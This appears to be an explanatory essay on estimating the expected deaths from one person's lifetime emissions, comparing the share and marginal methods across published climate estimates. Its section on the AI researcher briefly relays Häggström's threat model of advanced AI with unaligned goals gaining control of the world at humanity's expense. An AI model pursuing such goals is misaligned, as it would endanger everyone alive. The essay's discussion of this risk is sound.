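# Estimating the deaths caused by one person's lifetime emissions, and whether the same sum works for one AI researcher

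## What does it mean to assign future deaths to one person?

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet, and the warming kills people. Most of these deaths are still to come. Heat will cause many of them, and floods, failed crops, disease and war may cause many more. Since about 2011, some philosophers and economists have tried to estimate how many deaths one person causes through a lifetime of driving, flying, heating and eating. Their critics reply that one person's emissions are too small a share of the total to kill anyone. The same dispute can arise over artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers believe that advanced AI systems could kill everyone, and many people are helping to build them.

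Both disputes depend on an easily misread estimate, which attributes a fraction of a death, or perhaps one or two deaths, to someone who has never attacked anyone.

### One part in seven billion

One person's emissions seem negligible at first. James Garvey, a philosopher, put figures to this in *Climate Change and Causal Inefficacy* (2011). Humanity was then emitting 28.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and he estimated his own part at about 4 tonnes. That is 0.00000000014 of the total, or one part in about 7 billion. (Garvey prints a per cent sign after the figure, which makes it a hundred times too small.) The world was emitting roughly 1,000 tonnes a second, so it matched his annual emissions in a few thousandths of a second. Garvey did not deny having a share in the disaster, but he complained that the share is "so impossibly teeny" that it cannot move anyone to act.

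Four tonnes was probably too low. It is the world average, 28.4 billion tonnes divided among nearly 7 billion people. Later in the same article, Garvey gives figures that put the average person in Britain at about 10 tonnes and the average American at about 20. But using a higher figure does little to change the thought behind the sum, because one part in three billion is about as hard to care about as one part in seven billion.

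Avram Hiller gives the better reply to Garvey's sum in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, arguing that a minuscule proportion of the harm can still matter because the total harm may be so large. One seven-billionth of a traffic jam is negligible, but the same share of an event that kills seven billion people is one death. Suppose, as an invented figure between these extremes, that a single year's emissions eventually kill 7 million people. Garvey's share of that year's deaths is a thousandth of a death, and his share over eighty such years is about a twelfth. That is small, but most people would not call it nothing if the death were their own child's. This still leaves the question of what a twelfth of a death could be.

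### Expected deaths

Assigning future deaths to one person means calculating the expected deaths from their actions, a concept from probability theory. An action's expected deaths are the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the number of people who die in it, added up across all outcomes. Someone who takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 500 people causes 0.5 expected deaths (500 ÷ 1,000). If the same action also carries a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller accident that kills 20, that adds 0.2, for a total of 0.7.

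The 0.5 in this example is an average. If 10,000 people each took the first risk independently, about ten of them would kill 500 people each and the rest would kill no one. That makes about 5,000 deaths, or half a death per risk-taker. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, since a person taking the risk may reasonably expect no one to die.

An action can therefore do expected harm without doing any actual harm. The philosopher John Broome relies on this distinction. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome, 2024), he sums up his argument by saying that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Hiller compares emitting greenhouse gas to playing a kind of Russian roulette at very good odds. A player who lands on an empty chamber was lucky, but the risk was still there. He also asks what people would think of a Sunday drive if, each time, a machine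 drew a number between 1 and 100,000 and ruined a stranger's life whenever one particular number came up. He estimates that an ordinary 25-mile drive in a gas-guzzling car carries about that much risk.

An expected death has no named victim, partly because it is an average over possible outcomes, and in most of those outcomes there is no victim. But even when people do die, nobody can match a death to an emitter. Carbon dioxide from one exhaust pipe mixes with everyone else's, past and future, and all of it will contribute to a lethal heatwave decades from now. Philosophers have a good deal of trouble with diffuse harm, in which very many contributions produce the harm and none can be traced to a particular victim. Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who observed that people ordinarily assign blame by looking for a single cause, but climate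 change involves millions of people who have each made a tiny, almost imperceptible contribution.

Garvey illustrates the structure with a story by another philosopher, Jonathan Glover. A hundred villagers sit down to lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred armed bandits arrive. If every bandit takes one bowl, each has clearly robbed one villager. If every bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the bandits eat just as much and the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken more than one bean from anyone. It makes no sense for a villager to ask which bandit took her lunch, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody took it.

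Some estimators openly acknowledge that they can say little about the victims. In *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, Parncutt (2019) proposes a rule of thumb that burning a certain quantity of carbon causes one future death. He predicts only that the death will come in the next century or two, probably in a developing country.

### Two ways to work out one person's part

Estimators arrive at a personal figure by one of two routes. The share method starts from the total expected harm and multiplies it by the person's fraction of all the contributions. Garvey's fraction is an ingredient for a sum of this sort. The marginal method compares two worlds, one with the person's contribution and one without it, and takes the difference in expected harm between them. In symbols, let *H*(*T*) be the expected deaths when everyone's contributions add up to *T*, and let *e* be one person's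 contribution. Then:

- share method: *H*(*T*) × *e*/*T*
- marginal method: *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* − *e*)

In the bean thieves example, dividing the total harm among the bandits gives the same answer as measuring the difference one bandit makes. A hundred bandits steal ten thousand beans, so each bandit's share is a hundred. If one bandit stays at home and the others take no more than they would have, the villagers keep a hundred beans.

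The choice between the share method and the marginal method can make a very large difference in other cases. The magazine Philosophy Now retells a case that the British philosopher Derek Parfit devised to show this. A hundred people are in danger, four rescuers are enough to save them all, and a fifth joins in. Each of the five has saved 20 people by the share method. The fifth has saved nobody by the marginal method, because the hundred would have lived without him. Suppose he could have gone elsewhere and saved ten other people on his own. If he goes by shares, he will stay, because 20 is more than 10, and the ten will die. The same sums apply to five poisoners when four would have been enough to kill the hundred.

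The share method can also understate the difference one person makes. In a second version of the case, a hundred people can be rescued only if all four available people take part, and one of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the rescue is 25 lives, so by that method he should leave to save the fifty. But then all hundred die, whereas they would have lived if he had stayed.

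To measure what a person's choice does to the world, we should therefore use the marginal figure. The share is at best a convenient estimate of it. Hiller divides the total climate harm by the total emissions, but only to estimate the extra harm from one more action. He says he does not believe responsibility for group harms works by division. The estimate is exact when harm rises in strict proportion to the total, as with the beans. It fails when the harm or benefit arrives all at once, as when the fourth rescuer steps up. Broome holds that harm from greenhouse gas is roughly proportional to its quantity. If he is right, the climate looks more like the beans than the rescues, though how close to proportional the harm is remains open to argument.

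Published climate estimates use both routes. Parncutt's rule divides total predicted deaths by total carbon, which gives an average, so it belongs with the share method. The best-known marginal estimate comes from the economist R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), which counts the deaths that happen earlier than they would have without one particular extra tonne of emissions. Bressler defines the mortality cost of carbon as the expected number of extra deaths from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year.

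### Why a lifetime is a sensible unit

Garvey counted one year, but most people who have made such estimates since count a lifetime, because a large part of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries. Bressler points out that extra emissions in 2020 slightly raise temperatures all the way to 2100. Warming therefore depends mainly on cumulative emissions, the total that people have emitted so far, and much less on the rate in any one year. This is why Parncutt plots his predicted deaths against all the carbon that humanity has burned since industrialisation began.

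A tonne emitted at age twenty therefore has roughly the same effect as a tonne emitted at sixty, so it makes sense to add them together. Hiller argues that the earlier tonne is somewhat worse, because faster warming leaves people and other species less time to adapt. Still, a lifetime total reflects a person's effect on the climate, whereas a single year is an arbitrary part of it.

Bressler estimates the average American's lifetime emissions at 1,276 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 347 tonnes for the world average and 127 for India. He multiplied each population's 2017 emissions per head by its life expectancy at birth that year. For the United States, that means roughly 16 tonnes a year for a little under eighty years. The calculation doesn't track any real person's emissions over a lifetime, and it assumes that emissions per head never change, which is doubtful for a child born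 today. It also assigns each person a share of everything the country emits, including emissions from power stations and steelworks that no household controls.

Bressler converts the tonnes into deaths by asking what would happen if someone added all 1,276 of them in 2020, on top of what the world was already emitting. Columbia Climate School's article on the study, *More Carbon Emissions Will Kill More People. Here’s How Many*, cautions that the resulting 0.29 deaths is the expected effect of an extra batch of gas the size of an American's lifetime emissions, not a prediction that each living American will kill 0.29 people. In the same article, Bressler advises people not to take the number "too personally", because a person's emissions depend so much on the technology and culture of the place where they live. His advice is about blame and doesn't change the estimated effect.

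### The AI researcher

In the AI field, a capabilities researcher is someone who works on making AI systems more powerful, as distinct from making them safer. Very many such researchers contribute to these systems, working in competing companies and building on one another's results. An AI catastrophe here means an event caused by advanced AI that kills most or all of the people now alive.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that humans could, perhaps soon, build machines far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. He warns that unless the makers align the machines' goals with human ones, the machines may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. Everyone alive would then be in danger, including people who had nothing to do with AI. Häggström adds that AI companies have not asked these eight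 billion people for their permission.

If he is right about the danger, the capabilities researcher contributes to the risk of an AI catastrophe much as the driver contributes to climate change. Her work is a small part of a joint undertaking. The harm would be diffuse, since nobody could trace a particular person's death to a piece of her code. She could also have Garvey's thought, because the field is enormous and she is one person in it. The same two formulas can be applied to her contribution. The share method multiplies the expected deaths from the whole undertaking by her fraction of the work. The marginal method estimates how much lower the expected deaths would be if she had done something else with her life.

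Climate change will kill large numbers of people on almost any forecast, and the uncertainty is over how many. In the AI case, the deaths that matter to the sum would all come from one terrible outcome, which may never happen. One expected death, for the researcher, can be a one-in-eight-billion chance of killing all eight billion people. By the same arithmetic, Häggström notes, releasing an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks such a figure deserves very serious weight, but he will not rest the whole case on it, because theorists still disagree about whether it is sound to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss.

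He also declines to count people who might live in the distant future, though he has some sympathy with those who do. Including them would raise his figure from 8,000 to 10 billion, on one conservative estimate, and he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when the danger is to people already here. Counting only people now alive avoids that argument in the AI sum. The climate sum has to include some people not yet born, because they make up many of the people whom heat will kill in the 2090s.

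## How is one person's share of all climate deaths calculated?

People who use the share method nearly agree on one person's fraction of all emissions, but they disagree about the total harm, partly because most of it has yet to happen and partly because they count different things as harm.

The figure philosophers cite most often comes from *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, a 2011 paper by the American philosopher John Nolt. Nolt wanted to stop people from dismissing their own emissions, so he estimated that the average American, through a lifetime of emissions, is responsible for the serious suffering or death of one or two future people. Later researchers have mostly either built on that number or tried to replace it.

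### One part in two billion

Nolt considers an average American born in 1960 and counts emissions up to 2040. According to Jason Kawall's *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (2011), Nolt estimated this person's share of all the greenhouse gas contributing to human-caused climate change by that date at roughly one two-billionth.

This is about right, because two billion average Americans, each emitting Bressler's figure of 1,276 tonnes over a lifetime, would emit about 2.5 trillion tonnes, which is close to everything humanity has emitted since 1850.

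In *Climate harms* (2019), Garrett Cullity gets the same fraction from a single year's emissions. People emit about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the average person in the most energy-intensive countries accounts for 16 or 17 tonnes of it, or one part in 2.2 billion. National averages can mislead because they cover what a country's factories and power stations emit, whereas a person's consumption also causes emissions abroad. Cullity thinks the national average is a good enough guide for him because his country, Australia, has alternated between net exporter and net importer of emissions during his lifetime.

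Garvey's fraction was smaller because he assumed lower emissions. For someone who emits half as much as the average American, the fraction and the final figure are both half as large.

### Nolt's victims

Nolt supposed that climate change will make two billion people suffer or die over the next thousand years. The average American's share, one two-billionth of that total, is one person. On this reckoning, the harm builds up steadily as she emits. Kawall points out that by 2010, at the age of 50, she would already be responsible for more than half of the harm to that person.

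Later authors report Nolt's result differently. Kawall gives it as one person, Hiller as one to two and Cullity as two. The difference comes from the assumed total number of victims. Cullity says that Nolt assumed 4% of the world's population would suffer serious harm or death because of the emissions of people now living. If each American's share is one two-billionth, two victims per American means four billion victims in all, which is 4% of 100 billion. The earth has never held 100 billion people at once, so the percentage only makes sense if it refers to everyone who will live during the thousand years. (Four per cent of the eight billion people alive today would be 320 million, or about a sixth of a victim per American.) The result is one victim per American if 2% of those 100 billion people are victims, and two if 4% are.

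Cullity complains that Nolt gives no argument for the 4%. The complaint is serious because the result is proportional to the percentage. At 1% the average American harms half a person, and at 20% she harms ten. A reader who has no idea whether 1% or 20% is nearer the truth learns very little from the result.

Nolt counts people who are harmed as well as people who die, so a farmer who goes hungry after a failed harvest and a farmer who drowns in a flood each count as one victim. His result is therefore not a figure for expected deaths, although people sometimes repeat it as one. If, for illustration, one victim in ten died, his one or two victims would become 0.1 or 0.2 expected deaths. Kawall's worry is about what the number means, not the arithmetic. He argues that a two-billionth part in two billion deaths is no more like a killing than sharing a lethal dose of poison among two billion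 people would be.

### From a lifetime to a Sunday drive

Nolt's number covers a lifetime of emissions, which nobody chooses all at once. In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, Hiller scales it down to apply to ordinary choices. He takes the lower of Nolt's two figures, treats it as one entire lifetime's worth of serious harm, and divides that harm by the number of kilograms in a lifetime's emissions. He gets 0.43 person-hours of serious harm per kilogram of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. A person-hour is one hour of serious harm to one person.

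Hiller counts a life as about 25,000 days, or 600,000 hours. At 0.43 hours of life lost per kilogram, about 1,400 tonnes of emissions add up to one life, which is reasonably close to Bressler's 1,276 tonnes. A 25-mile drive in a gas-guzzling car emits 14.1 kilograms, which at the same rate takes away about six hours of life, so Hiller thinks the driver does, on average, as much harm as someone who ruins a stranger's afternoon.

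An obvious objection is that ruining one afternoon for each of 100,000 people is nowhere near as bad as ruining one person's life, even if the hours add up to the same total. Hiller replies that he uses "afternoon" only as a name for a quantity, one hundred-thousandth of the harm of losing a life. But he is also willing to grant the objection and read the figure as a risk of ruining somebody's life. Six hours is one part in 100,000 of a 600,000-hour life, which gives the odds in his random-number machine. The second reading is better because it doesn't require comparing spoiled afternoons with deaths.

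Neither reading is more reliable than Nolt's guess about the total, and Hiller adds an assumption that raises the figure. Nolt counts people who suffer or die, but Hiller counts each of them as a full lifetime of harm, as if even those who only suffer had lost their whole lives.

Broome, in *How much harm does each of us do?*, estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of about half a year, or six to seven years, depending on how the world responds to climate change. Hiller (2023), in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, now accepts that range as plausible, with some reservations, and takes it to apply to 1,200 tonnes of emissions. At those rates, the Sunday drive shortens other people's lives by a total of roughly three to forty minutes, down from the earlier estimate of six hours.

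Hiller compares the climate harm from driving with the harm from road accidents. The average American passenger vehicle emits about 404 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, or 40,400 tonnes over 100 million miles. That much gas destroys about 17 years of life by Broome's lower estimate and about 220 by his higher one. US traffic crashes killed 1.11 people per 100 million miles in 2019. The climate harm is therefore a little below the harm from crashes on the lower estimate and well above it on the higher. Even after the reduction, anyone who thinks dangerous driving matters has some reason to think the exhaust matters too.

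### Cullity's quarter of a death

Cullity tries to give the total a better basis. He writes the share method as

*E* = *H* × *P*

where *E* is the expected harm from his lifetime emissions, *H* is all the harm that the world's emissions during his lifetime will ever do, and *P* is his fraction of those emissions. He justifies the multiplication by saying that his emissions are no more and no less likely than anyone else's to set off something harmful. To find *H*, he starts from existing death counts and projects them forward:

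1. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that climate change caused 150,000 deaths in 2000. For 2010 the Global Humanitarian Forum, a non-profit body, put the figure at 300,000, with another 325 million people seriously affected, meaning that they needed emergency assistance or that their livelihoods suffered badly.
2. Cullity supposes that he will live another 35 years. If carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising by 2 parts per million a year, it will reach 470 parts per million by the time he dies. He then holds it there, because he wants to count the harm from emissions in his lifetime and not from later ones.
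3. At that concentration, he estimates conservatively, the world will eventually settle at about 1.8°C above its pre-industrial temperature.
4. He takes it that the world warmed by about half a degree between 2000 and 2010, to 1°C above the pre-industrial level, while annual deaths rose by 150,000. The remaining 0.8 of a degree, at the same rate, adds 240,000 more. That makes 540,000 deaths a year. If serious effects keep pace with deaths, they reach 585 million a year.
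5. Over a thousand years, these become 540 million deaths and 585 billion serious effects. The second number is larger than the number of people likely to live in that time, so some people must appear in it more than once.
6. One two-billionth of each is 0.27 deaths and about 290 serious effects.

Cullity rounds the first figure to a quarter of a death. Unlike Nolt's total, his *H* has a stated source for each input, so a critic can replace one input without discarding the rest.

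Step 4 needs replacing because global temperature has been rising by about 0.2 degrees a decade, so half a degree is too much for 2000 to 2010. If deaths doubled over only 0.2 degrees of warming, the same extrapolation gives 900,000 deaths a year and *E* becomes 0.45. His annual toll also counts deaths from all human-caused warming, including the part due to coal people burned before he was born, whereas *P* is supposed to be his fraction of the emissions since his birth. *H* is therefore somewhat too large for the *P* he multiplies it by, which partly offsets the first error.

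Cullity regards the quarter of a death as a lower bound. The WHO left out many kinds of climate harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expects the second degree of warming to hurt people more than the first. About 90% of the deaths in his starting figures come from gradual environmental damage, which leads to malnutrition and disease and can keep getting worse long after temperatures have settled.

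These are good reasons to raise the annual toll, but the last also suggests a reason to lower it. Malnutrition and infectious disease kill mostly poor people. If the world gets much richer over the next few centuries, far fewer people will be at risk of dying from them, however hot it is. Projecting today's pattern of deaths to the year 3000 assumes that people will remain about as vulnerable as they were in 2010. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 0.27.

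### Where the estimates part company

| Estimate | Total harm | Time span | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt, lower figure | 2 billion people suffer or die | 1,000 years | 1 in 2 billion | 1 person |
| Nolt, higher figure | 4 billion people suffer or die | 1,000 years | 1 in 2 billion | 2 people |
| Hiller, one 25-mile drive | 2 billion whole lives | 1,000 years | about 1 in 200 trillion | 6 person-hours, or a 1-in-100,000 risk to a life |
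| Cullity, deaths | 540 million deaths | 1,000 years | 1 in 2 billion | 0.27 deaths |
| Cullity, serious effects | 585 billion effects | 1,000 years | 1 in 2 billion | about 290 effects |

The lifetime estimates use the same fraction and time span, so they differ only in their totals. Nolt's two billion victims are nearly four times as many as Cullity's deaths, but very few compared with Cullity's 585 billion serious effects. Much of the difference depends on what each author counts as harm. The average American harms people hundreds of times if receiving an emergency food parcel is enough to make someone a victim, but causes only a fraction of one expected death.

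Broome avoids the choice by counting lost time. In his book *Climate Matters* (2012), he estimates that the lifetime emissions of a person who lives a normal life in a rich country will, very roughly, wipe out more than six months of healthy human life. This kind of measure counts illness as well as death, and it gives more weight to a child's death than to that of someone who had a year left to live.

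The WHO's figures allow a rough comparison between Cullity's 0.27 deaths and Broome's six months. For 2000, the WHO reported 150,000 deaths and 5.5 million lost disability-adjusted life years, a unit equal to one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. That is about 37 healthy years per death, so 0.27 deaths corresponds to about ten years of healthy life, some twenty times Broome's figure. Broome does not think six months is trivial, and maintains in *A Reply To My Critics* that each tonne a rich person emits does far more harm than avoiding it would cost that person.

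### What the thousand years do

Nolt and Cullity both count deaths over a thousand years, so the time span doesn't account for any difference between their answers, but it greatly affects the size of both. At a constant 540,000 deaths a year, each extra century adds 0.027 deaths to one person's share. If the count stops after a hundred years, that share falls from a quarter of a death to about one thirty-seventh. The count would have to stop after about fifty years to match Broome's figure of six months of healthy life.

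A thousand years is also not a natural stopping point. Cullity relies on the IPCC's finding that today's emissions will affect temperatures for more than a thousand years. If the same toll continued for ten thousand years, he would be responsible for 2.7 deaths. The toll would presumably change long before then, but that is equally a reason to doubt the later centuries of the thousand-year calculation.

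The thousand years apply to the deaths, not the emissions. Nolt stops counting emissions in 2040, and Cullity stops at his own death. Kawall considers what happens if emissions continue too. He suggests that a couple who have one child fewer than they had planned may prevent forty descendants, one in each generation for forty generations, and all their emissions. This would do far more than cutting the couple's own emissions. But the sum depends on people still emitting greenhouse gas in the thirtieth century, which is a much stronger assumption than that the gas already in the air will still be warming the planet then.

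Someone might find a way to remove that gas from the air within a few centuries, which would stop the deaths. Cullity considers this possibility but refuses to reduce his figure for it. In his view, the full size of the threat an action creates counts against it, even if the people under threat may manage to save themselves.

That may be right about blame, but a figure for expected deaths has to include the outcomes in which somebody removes the carbon. Suppose there is an even chance that people will remove it after 200 years, and that otherwise it does harm for the full thousand. The average duration is then 600 years, and expected deaths fall from 0.27 to 0.16. Cullity's figure is better understood as the average number of deaths his emissions would cause if nobody ever intervened.

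Bressler's estimate of 0.29 deaths for an average American lifetime is close to Cullity's 0.27, but the two cover different time spans. Bressler counts deaths only up to 2100, and Cullity's method would give about 0.02 if it stopped in the same year. The similar totals shouldn't reassure anyone, because the estimates differ more than tenfold on how many people the emissions will kill this century.

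## How many deaths does one more tonne of carbon dioxide cause?

An estimate of one person's share of all climate deaths is only as reliable as the estimate of the total. The marginal method does not need that total.

Modellers compare the world with and without some extra carbon dioxide in four steps:

1. Take a forecast of the world's emissions and add a pulse of carbon dioxide in one year.
2. Use a climate model to find how much warmer the pulse makes each later year.
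3. Apply a mortality function, which is a curve relating the rise in the death rate to the amount of warming.
4. Count the extra deaths in each year and add them up.

For a single tonne, this comes to

deaths per tonne = Σ *s*(*W*ₜ) × *w*ₜ × *D*ₜ

The sum runs over every year *t* from the pulse to the end of the count. *W*ₜ is the warming the world has reached by that year, *w*ₜ is the tiny amount the tonne adds to it, and *D*ₜ is the number of people who would die that year without climate change. The slope of the mortality function, *s*, is the proportional rise in the death rate for one further degree. The formula does not include the total number of climate deaths.

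The extra deaths are early deaths, and one that comes a week early counts the same as one that comes forty years early.

### Bressler's 2021 estimate

Bressler started from DICE-2016, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links economic growth to emissions, emissions to temperature, and temperature to lost economic output. Bressler estimated that deaths made up less than 5% of the climate damage in that model, so he added a mortality function and called the extended model DICE-EMR.

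To draw the curve, he surveyed 100 studies of climate and death. Many covered too small an area, and few allowed for people adapting to heat. He kept three: a 2014 report by the WHO, a 2017 article in *Lancet Planetary Health*, and a 2019 report by the Climate Impact Lab, a research group that estimates the costs of climate change. He weighted them equally and fitted a quadratic curve, because a straight line fitted badly. When the world is 4.1°C warmer than before industrialisation, the curve puts the death rate 3.8% above what it would otherwise be.

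All three studies have faults. The *Lancet Planetary Health* article covers only about 40% of the world's people, mostly in richer places, and assumes no adaptation. The WHO report counts deaths from heat but doesn't subtract the deaths from cold that warming prevents. The final figure doesn't depend heavily on either study. Dropping the article raises it by a fifth, and dropping the report raises it by about 5%.

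The final figure is 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne emitted in 2020, counting deaths up to 2100. That is 226 deaths per million tonnes, or one death per 4,434 tonnes. A typical American coal-fired power station causes 904 deaths with a single year's emissions, at this rate. The same rate gives the 0.29 deaths for an average American lifetime, and 0.08 for the world average. (Bressler's 2020 working paper had 2.35 × 10⁻⁴ and one death per 4,262 tonnes, and people still quote those numbers occasionally.)

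Bressler adds all the emissions in 2020 and counts deaths only up to 2100. Spreading the emissions over a real lifetime would lower the estimate of 0.29 deaths, unless the count also continued past 2100, because a tonne that a young American emits in 2060 would have only forty years to cause deaths that are counted.

### Why the curve matters

Bressler's curve is nearly flat at first, with climate change causing about 100,000 temperature-related deaths a year below 2°C of warming, but it rises to over four million a year at 4°C. Deaths increase this steeply mainly because very hot days become much more frequent as the average temperature rises, and on the worst of them the body cannot shed heat fast enough to survive.

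The same extra carbon dioxide therefore does more harm later in the century. In Bressler's model, a million tonnes emitted in 2020 kills five people between 2046 and 2050, when the world is 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, and 40 between 2096 and 2100, when it is 4°C warmer.

These results come from a high-emissions forecast in which warming reaches 4.1°C by 2100. Bressler also ran the model with the emissions path that is optimal once deaths are counted, in which the world stops emitting by 2050 and warms by 2.4°C. The figure then falls by 53%, to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne, or 0.14 deaths for an American's lifetime emissions. Total deaths fall much further, from 83 million to 9 million, because they depend on the height of the curve of deaths against warming, while the harm from one more tonne depends on its slope.

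The Climate Impact Lab finds a similar pattern in monetary terms. It estimates the mortality cost of a tonne at $36.6 if emissions stay high and $17.1 if they are moderate, also a fall of 53%. Between the same two scenarios, the total mortality cost at the end of the century falls by about 84%. The agreement with Bressler is encouraging, but the two results are not fully independent, because an earlier version of the Lab's work is one of Bressler's three inputs.

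A forecast of 4.1°C now looks too high. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, puts expected warming at roughly 2.6°C by 2100 under existing policies, and closer to 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than scientists think. Interpolating between Bressler's two results gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne at 2.6°C, or 0.15 deaths per American lifetime, which is about half the figure newspapers quote.

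A one-in-ten chance of reaching 4°C, with warming of 2.6°C otherwise, would raise the figure only from 0.15 to 0.17. The slope of a quadratic curve rises linearly with temperature, so the average slope depends only on the average temperature, which would be 2.74°C in this case. The hotter outcome would count for more if the curve bent upwards more sharply than a quadratic.

### Why the range crosses zero

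Bressler's low estimate is −1.71 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne and his high estimate is 6.78 × 10⁻⁴. For an American's lifetime emissions, the range is about −0.22 to 0.87 deaths, where a negative number means that the emissions save lives.

That is possible because cold kills people too, and at present it kills far more than heat does. The Breakthrough Institute's *Human Deaths from Hot and Cold Temperatures and Implications for Climate Change* cites an estimate that temperature contributes to 5.1 million deaths a year, 4.6 million of them due to cold. With those figures, an 11% fall in deaths from cold would cancel a doubling of deaths from heat. Whether warming kills or saves people on balance depends on whether the rise in heat deaths exceeds the fall in cold deaths, and both changes are large and uncertain. In Bressler's low curve, the fall in cold deaths is larger.

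The range is not a proper confidence interval. One of the three studies gives its low estimate as the 10th percentile and another as the 2.5th, while the WHO reports its lowest result. Bressler can say only that his own low estimate is below the 10th percentile. The range also reflects only uncertainty about how temperature affects death rates, since he holds the climate model and the emissions forecast fixed. His central estimate is near the middle of the range, so it is reasonable to treat it as an average over the possibilities, which is what calculating expected deaths requires.

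Emissions would still do harm if the net number of deaths were near zero, because warming kills different people from those it saves. Bressler's 2025 dissertation, *Life, Death, and Pigouvian Taxes*, reports a study of Mexico in which people under 35 account for 75% of recent heat deaths and people aged 50 and over account for 96% of cold deaths. Exchanging one cold death for one heat death leaves the count unchanged but loses many years of life. Mexico may be unusual in this respect, since it has some of the world's worst humid heat.

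### Deaths outside the count

Bressler's figure covers only deaths from heat and cold, not those from floods, hunger, infectious disease or war. The WHO report contains projections for undernutrition, malaria, dengue and diarrhoea, but he left them out so that readers would know exactly which deaths the curve covers. He also left out the lives that cleaner air would save if people burned less fuel. He told Columbia Climate School that his estimate could "be a vast underestimate."

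Cullity's estimate of a quarter of a death consists mainly of deaths from hunger and disease, which Bressler omits. Someone who believed both estimates would therefore have more reason to add them than to treat one as confirming the other.

Modellers leave out war and famine caused by warming because nobody has good global projections for them. This amounts to assuming that warming causes no deaths from either, which is almost certainly wrong for hunger and harder to judge for war. The omissions mostly make the estimates too low, which weakens the case for taking the negative end of the range at face value.

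### Bressler's newer model

In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) replaced DICE with a model that covers 184 countries separately and projects deaths to 2300. He ran it 10,000 times, varying emissions, population, economic growth, the climate's response and the effect of temperature on deaths. The median emissions path is close to a standard moderate scenario, so the model doesn't depend on warming reaching 4.1°C.

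Its central result is 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne emitted in 2025, or one death per 7,309 tonnes. An average American's lifetime emissions would cause about 0.17 deaths, roughly half of them within a century of the emissions.

This result assumes that people protect themselves better from heat as they get richer, by buying air conditioners, moving to cooler places or no longer working outdoors at midday. If they gain no such protection, the figure nearly triples to 3.93 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.50 deaths per American lifetime, and deaths from a pulse emitted in 2025 keep rising until 2166 instead of peaking in 2041. This estimate depends more on how fast poor countries grow richer, and on whether their people spend the money on keeping cool, than the earlier one did on the choice between 2.4°C and 4.1°C.

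Based on the country figures, about 83% of the deaths are likely to occur in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and 75% in Southern Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. Europe and the Western Hemisphere each account for 2%. Some rich, cold countries have slightly fewer deaths. Emitting 713,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide saves one life in those countries and kills 99 people in the others.

The newer model also gives reason to doubt the older one. Without extra protection from heat, ten million tonnes kills at most 17 people a year in the 2025 model. In the 2021 model the same quantity kills 80 a year by the late 2090s. The older model assumes a hotter world, but that is probably not the whole explanation, as a rough calculation shows:

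- On the 2021 curve, yearly deaths climb from about 100,000 at 2°C to 4.6 million at 4.1°C. Near the top, the curve adds about 3 million deaths a year per further degree.
- Two trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by roughly one degree, so a million tonnes warm it by about half a millionth of a degree.
- Multiplying the two gives 1.5 deaths a year, or about 8 in five years. Bressler reports 40 for the last five years of the century.

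DICE runs in five-year steps. Confusing one year's emissions with five years' would produce a gap of about this size, though that is only a guess at the cause. If the whole estimate were five times too high, one American's lifetime emissions would cause about 0.06 deaths by 2100 instead of 0.29.

The 2025 figure is therefore the better one to use, although 0.29 is still better known. It uses a newer climate model and assumes more plausible emissions, and the same rough calculation does not count against it.

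### Other methods

Broome's 2021 figures are six or seven lost years of life if the world's response to climate change is very weak, and about half a year if it is moderately strong. Calculating an expected harm from these figures requires a probability for each response. At even odds the average is about three and a half years, almost all of it from the weak response. Broome's estimate falls by more than nine-tenths between the weak and moderately strong responses, whereas Bressler's falls by half between 4.1°C and 2.4°C of warming. Together, the two sets of estimates would imply about 22 lost years of life per death in the high-emissions case and fewer than four in the low-emissions case, so converting deaths into years at a fixed rate cannot reconcile them.

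The Climate Impact Lab has better data than anyone else. Its study *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020) used local records from 40 countries, which the Lab says cover 399 million deaths, to estimate how temperature affects death rates at different ages. The study then extended the results to countries without records. It divided the world into 24,378 regions and estimated the relationship between temperature and death rates separately for each, taking account of the region's climate and income.

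They publish a sum of money for a single tonne, which is hard to convert back into deaths because it includes what people spend on adapting and values deaths in rich places more highly than deaths in poor ones. Bressler points out that in the 2019 version the cost of a tonne rises from $38.1 to $149 if every life is valued equally at the global average, although the projected deaths are the same.

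The Lab's projected death tolls have also changed. An early summary projected 1.5 million extra deaths a year by 2100 if emissions continued to grow. The final study projects 104 extra deaths per 100,000 people, which adaptation reduces by 29% to about 74. For a population of ten billion, that is over seven million deaths a year. New assumptions about population and income may explain some of the difference, but a fivefold change within one research programme suggests that all these figures are imprecise.

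Pearce and Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, use a much simpler method. Burning a trillion tonnes of carbon will warm the world by about 2°C, and they suppose that this much warming will kill a billion people. That works out to one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon.

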